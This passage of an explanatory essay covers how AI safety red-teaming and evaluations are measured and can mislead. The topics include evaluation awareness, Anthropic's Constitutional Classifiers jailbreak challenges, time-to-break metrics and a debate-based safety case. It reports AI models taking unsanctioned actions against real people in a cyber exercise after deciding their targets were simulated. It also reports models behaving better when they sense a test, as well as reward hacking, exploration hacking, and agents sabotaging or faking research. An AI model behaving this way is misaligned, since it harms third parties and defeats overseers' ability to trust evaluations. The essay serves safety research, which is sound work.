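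Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other such signals or making random changes had much smaller effects. The ordinary test therefore probably made this model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

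Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its performance a lot if the description was correct and worsened it a lot if the description was wrong. A model's performance may therefore depend more on what it believes a test is for than on whether it recognises the test.

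Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

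They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that excuses its behaviour this way in a test could do the same when the situation is real.

Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test caused this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same disagreement could arise over almost any improvement in a test that models can recognise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

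### Adversary models that attack badly

When a model plays the adversary, the search may fail because the model refuses to attack or lacks the skill. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 refused to attack in 64% of runs, even though AISI used a version without the usual safeguards, 凤凰网 reported. If half of the remaining attempts had succeeded, counting refusals as failed attacks would have given a success rate of 18% instead of 50%. AISI excluded refusals, which is better but can still mislead if the model tends to refuse the attacks most likely to work.

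AuditBench shows how a willing adversary can fail. One tool let the agent make the target continue raw text outside the chat format. This often exposed the planted behaviour, but in two thirds of the runs that offered the tool, the agent never used it. Another tool let the agent write the opening words of the target's reply, but the agent often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, so it learned little.

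Extra information sometimes made the agent perform worse. With summaries of conversations from Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, it succeeded in 30.9% of runs instead of 35.5%. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. One target was trained to become more and more enthusiastic, and the summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

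An adversary model with access to a good method may not try it properly, so for now testers need to check the transcripts to see whether it did. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents improve.

### Errors in scoring

Even a successful attack is useless to the tester if the scorer doesn't recognise it. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the scorer catches, and e the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is then

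m = fs + (1 − f)e

Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time, and the scorer catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs. The measured rate is about 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 86% of the flagged outputs are acceptable. If people review every flagged output and remove the false alarms, the measured rate falls to 0.08%, which is too low because nobody reviewed the failures the scorer missed.

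A tester who knows s and e can correct for both errors by solving the equation for f:

f = (m − e)/(s − e)

When failures are rare, the result is very sensitive to e. In the example, a tester who believed e was 0.4% instead of 0.5% would estimate a failure rate of 0.23%, more than twice the true rate.

Estimating s is harder than estimating e because it requires a collection of known failures. UK AISI used such a collection to test a program that detects cheating by models. Its researchers repeatedly adjusted the program to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. They describe the resulting counts as lower bounds because the program may still miss some cases. It could miss more than this test suggests if people tend to notice the same obvious kinds of cheating that the program does.

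A flaw in the task can also produce a misleading score. AISI accidentally misconfigured one cybersecurity test so that nobody could solve it. The model's failure therefore didn't show that it lacked ability. Its persistent attempts to cheat were informative, but a score for solving the task would not have recorded them. AuditBench scores can also mislead. Llama had some quirks before the researchers planted any, so the scorer could mark an agent wrong for reporting a real problem.

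### What has helped

Access to a model's internals sometimes helps. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five kinds of tool that read or alter the target's internal activity. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. In one of the best cases, an internal tool raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two tools that used only the model's text output reached 15.

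Similarly, Taylor and colleagues' detector, which was trained on internal activity, correctly flagged one underperforming model across many tasks but also flagged harmless habits such as double negatives. Testers who have the weights may find it more useful to change the model's internal activity than to read it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests, in which changing its internal activity made it behave as it did with real users.

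Varied attacks helped more in AuditBench. The three best tools used a second model to write many different prompts, so the agent didn't have to think of them all. One of these tools had the target write messages as if it were the user. A model whose planted behaviour was flattering Anthropic researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. But on the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than about two percentage points.

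Different searches also miss different things. With Petri's summaries, the agent detected undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with the other search, but it detected excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. A developer could therefore benefit from running both, even though Petri did worse on average.

Some failures occur before outside testers see the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught several recent incidents, which happened earlier in development. In November 2026, Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine models during training and internal use.

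More realistic tests can make models much less likely to recognise that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Models showed signs of believing they were being tested about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

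These simulations also predicted how behaviour would change after release. In 13 cases across several releases, the frequency of a given kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

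Simulated deployment estimates failures in ordinary use, so it covers only situations that users already bring about. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 replies. A failure that an attacker could cause every time might occur far less often than that in ordinary conversations, so finding it would still require adversarial search.

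## From a failed attack to a safety claim

Suppose a red team attacks a system and finds no serious failure. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the team was to find a failure if one existed. Let d be that probability, the detection rate, and let π be the probability before the test that a serious failure exists. By Bayes' rule, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

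The numerator is the chance that a failure exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, whether or not a failure exists. Suppose the initial probability that a failure exists is 50%. Finding nothing lowers it to about 17% for a search with an 80% detection rate, but only to about 41% for a search with a 30% detection rate.

A starting point of 50% may also be too optimistic. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 its testers had found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request) for every system they had tested. If someone therefore starts at 95%, an unsuccessful search with an 80% detection rate would lower their estimate only to 79%.

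A second failed search for attacks adds evidence of safety only if it could have found attacks that the first one missed. For example, if there is a 50% probability that a successful attack exists, and each search has a 30% chance of finding it if it does, then two independent failures lower that probability to 33%. If both searches would miss the same attacks, the probability stays at 41%, where it was after the first failure.

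Experiments with planted faults can estimate d, but the estimate supports a claim about risk only if several conditions hold. The adversary must be at least as strong as the real attackers and have at least as large a budget. The search must cover the situations that matter, and the scorer must recognise a success. The system in use must also be the one the team tested.

Small shortfalls in a search combine to make a failed attack weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a team would find 80% of the failures in the areas it searches, but it searches only 70% of the relevant areas and its scorer recognises 90% of successful attacks. The overall detection rate is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. If the team initially thought there was a 50% chance that a failure existed, an unsuccessful search lowers that to 33%, compared with 17% if the detection rate were 80%.

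Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

The last condition often fails because developers keep changing their systems. In 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The updates probably helped, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much.

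### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have undergone some of the largest published tests of a single defence. These filter models check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They learn from examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was designed and could earn up to $15,000 per report. About 183 were active over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

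None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine had more than six answers at that level. None had more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to release. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the test. The most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring rubric. They reworded questions until the questions were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to match many of the rubric's points.

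One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. It worked because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, since the classifier had worked. Leaving it out is reasonable for a claim about the classifier, but the system as a whole had still failed.

The developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would also reveal a concerning gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this calculation assumes the steps are independent. A trick that works on one step will often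 work on the next, so the real chance could be much higher. An expert may also need help with only one step.

### What the public challenge changed

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic announced the first prizes on the third day, so the incentive changed during the test.

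If the public challenge had lasted only five days, nobody would have broken the system. The break is also consistent with the earlier program, which found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. If people find them at a constant rate per hour, that result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one per 1,580 hours. At the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the earlier program would have had a 28% chance of finding none. This comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but it shows how little even thousands of hours of testing can rule out.

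Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix the weaknesses those users found. However, real attackers can take longer than a week.

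### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four designs, again by paying outsiders to attack them. The paper counted a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got answers to all eight.

| Design | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
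|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

In the production system, a simple detector reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so it didn't achieve its result by blocking ordinary users, as the 2025 prototype did.

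The zero in the third row was misleading. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the last row could be misleading for the same reason.

The production system's lower failure rate is also weak evidence that it is the most robust. If it failed at the third design's rate, it would have an expected 1.7 failures in 198,000 queries and a 48% chance of at most one. Even at the first design's rate, that chance would be 12%. The attackers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours on the production system, which is compatible with a rate of up to one per 580 hours.

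A successful attack can also be less useful than it looks, because it can make the model less accurate. Two attacks of the kind that evaded the oldest design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

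### Hours and money as measures of robustness

Since testers eventually break most systems, many now report how much effort a break took, which can be counted in different ways. The one serious failure in Anthropic's production system took its finder 30 hours, while all the participants together spent 1,736 hours. The first figure suggests how long a talented attacker might need, and the second how many hours a similar group would spend per success. An average over successful attackers leaves out everyone who failed.

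AISI measures the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method, and the second took over 7 hours and required a new one. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

This improvement was not general. The head of AISI's red team said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Breaking a model could take about 10 minutes for less heavily defended kinds of request. A single figure for a model can therefore be very misleading.

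The figures from 2026 are similar. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak took six hours to develop. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026. The fixes may explain part of this, but FAR.AI also used a different kind of search. It tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen with expert guidance, then estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If it found none, it gave a statistical lower bound on that cost. In the simplest calculation, 1,000 failed tries show with 95% confidence that a success takes at least about 330 tries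 on average. The bound applies only to random search through the same pool of techniques.

Automation makes hours of human work a less stable measure of how hard a system is to break. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. With such a tool, a break may take little human time but a lot of computing, so a report needs to give both figures.

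This series of measurements may not continue. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) that AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies. AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it has not lost access entirely.

### From effort to risk

Knowing that a break takes seven hours is not enough to estimate how much harm will follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to make that estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer wants to show that the expected large-scale harm stays below a set threshold.

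Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then try to get the AI system to fulfil them, and a curve for each member shows how many requests the system had fulfilled after a given time. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates them into a smooth trend. To calculate expected harm from this trend, the developer also has to estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist and what they could do with the answers.

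Suppose 1,000 people a year want such help, and 2% of them have the skill and patience for a ten-hour attack. About 20 will succeed. But if one of them publishes a method that anyone can copy, nearly all 1,000 might succeed. The risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer finds and blocks published methods, and a test that measures the time to the first break doesn't measure this. Google DeepMind says red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

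### A safety case based on debate

The same kind of argument can be made for an oversight protocol. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest, which here means that its answers are correct. The case has four main claims:

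| Claim | Main evidence needed | Where adversarial tests could help |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the agent play debate nearly as well as possible | Proof that affordable good players exist, and evidence that the agent isn't holding back | Training a critic further against the frozen agent |
| An agent that plays this well makes few mistakes | Proofs about the protocol, and measurements of judges' errors | Trial debates with dishonest debaters, and a search for overlooked flaws |
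| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | Checking that the training is set up correctly |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Attempts at sabotage with fewer actions |

The main obstacle to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the agent, Alice, and training her opponent, Bob, to beat her. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But the same system plays both roles in training, so Bob might hold back too. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that the models have not left large rewards unexplored, but say nobody knows how to get one.

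For the second claim, they compare debate with an ideal procedure that would follow every argument and counterargument to the end and have a simulated human judge each one. Running it would take far too much computation, so the developer needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers, and no number of failed attacks can replace that proof. The developer also needs evidence that the ideal procedure is usually right. Trial debates can measure how often people misjudge questions with known answers, for example in mathematics, but the error rate may differ for research questions that nobody can check. Kenton and colleagues' training results, in which the critic learned to sway the judge with rhetoric, suggest that this evidence will be hard to get.

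The third claim relies on using debate to judge the agent's actions for as long as it is in use, and on retraining it regularly. The fourth uses the resulting error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and needs ten wrong actions to sabotage the research. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and made 100 errors in the next would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, and resetting the data centre is meant to prevent that coordination.

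The case therefore limits the average error rate and relies on the restricted setting to make the worst case tolerable. It doesn't work where a few errors could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues conclude that even for the restricted setting, the argument is not strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases of this kind. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after development, while engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Red teaming done after the design is finished can reveal a flaw too late for the developer to fix it easily.

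### What a report has to state

A reader can estimate the detection rate only if the testers describe their search, including what access they had, which can make a large difference. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI's testers could use versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent without the usual refusals. The time they needed isn't comparable with the time an outsider would need with only the finished product.

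The budget should include people, their skill, hours, queries and computing power. UK AISI found that raising an agent's computing power limit changes how capable it appears, so a result under a low limit may not hold for an attacker who can pay for more.

Testers should also report their stopping rule. A team that stops at its first success has measured how long it took to find one break, but not how many others exist. If a search fails, it matters whether the team ran out of time while still making progress or had already run out of ideas.

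Success rates need a clear denominator. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming, warns against comparing the share of single attempts that succeed with the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. It cites an experiment in which Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of harmful requests when each was repeated 50 times without a jailbreak.

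The average success rate per attempt also does not show how much the chance of success varies between requests. For example, if 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed request never helps. The chapter therefore suggests reporting how the success probabilities are distributed across requests.

A report should also show how the team divided its effort between breadth and depth. Given 50 hours of testing, fifty people who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack are more likely to notice an undefended area, while five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind are more likely to break a strong defence. The chapter recommends specifying in advance which kinds of attack to cover, how many tests of each to run, how difficult they should be and what counts as a failure. It also recommends testing harmless requests, since a model that refuses too much will otherwise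 look robust, and checking whether the judge makes more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.
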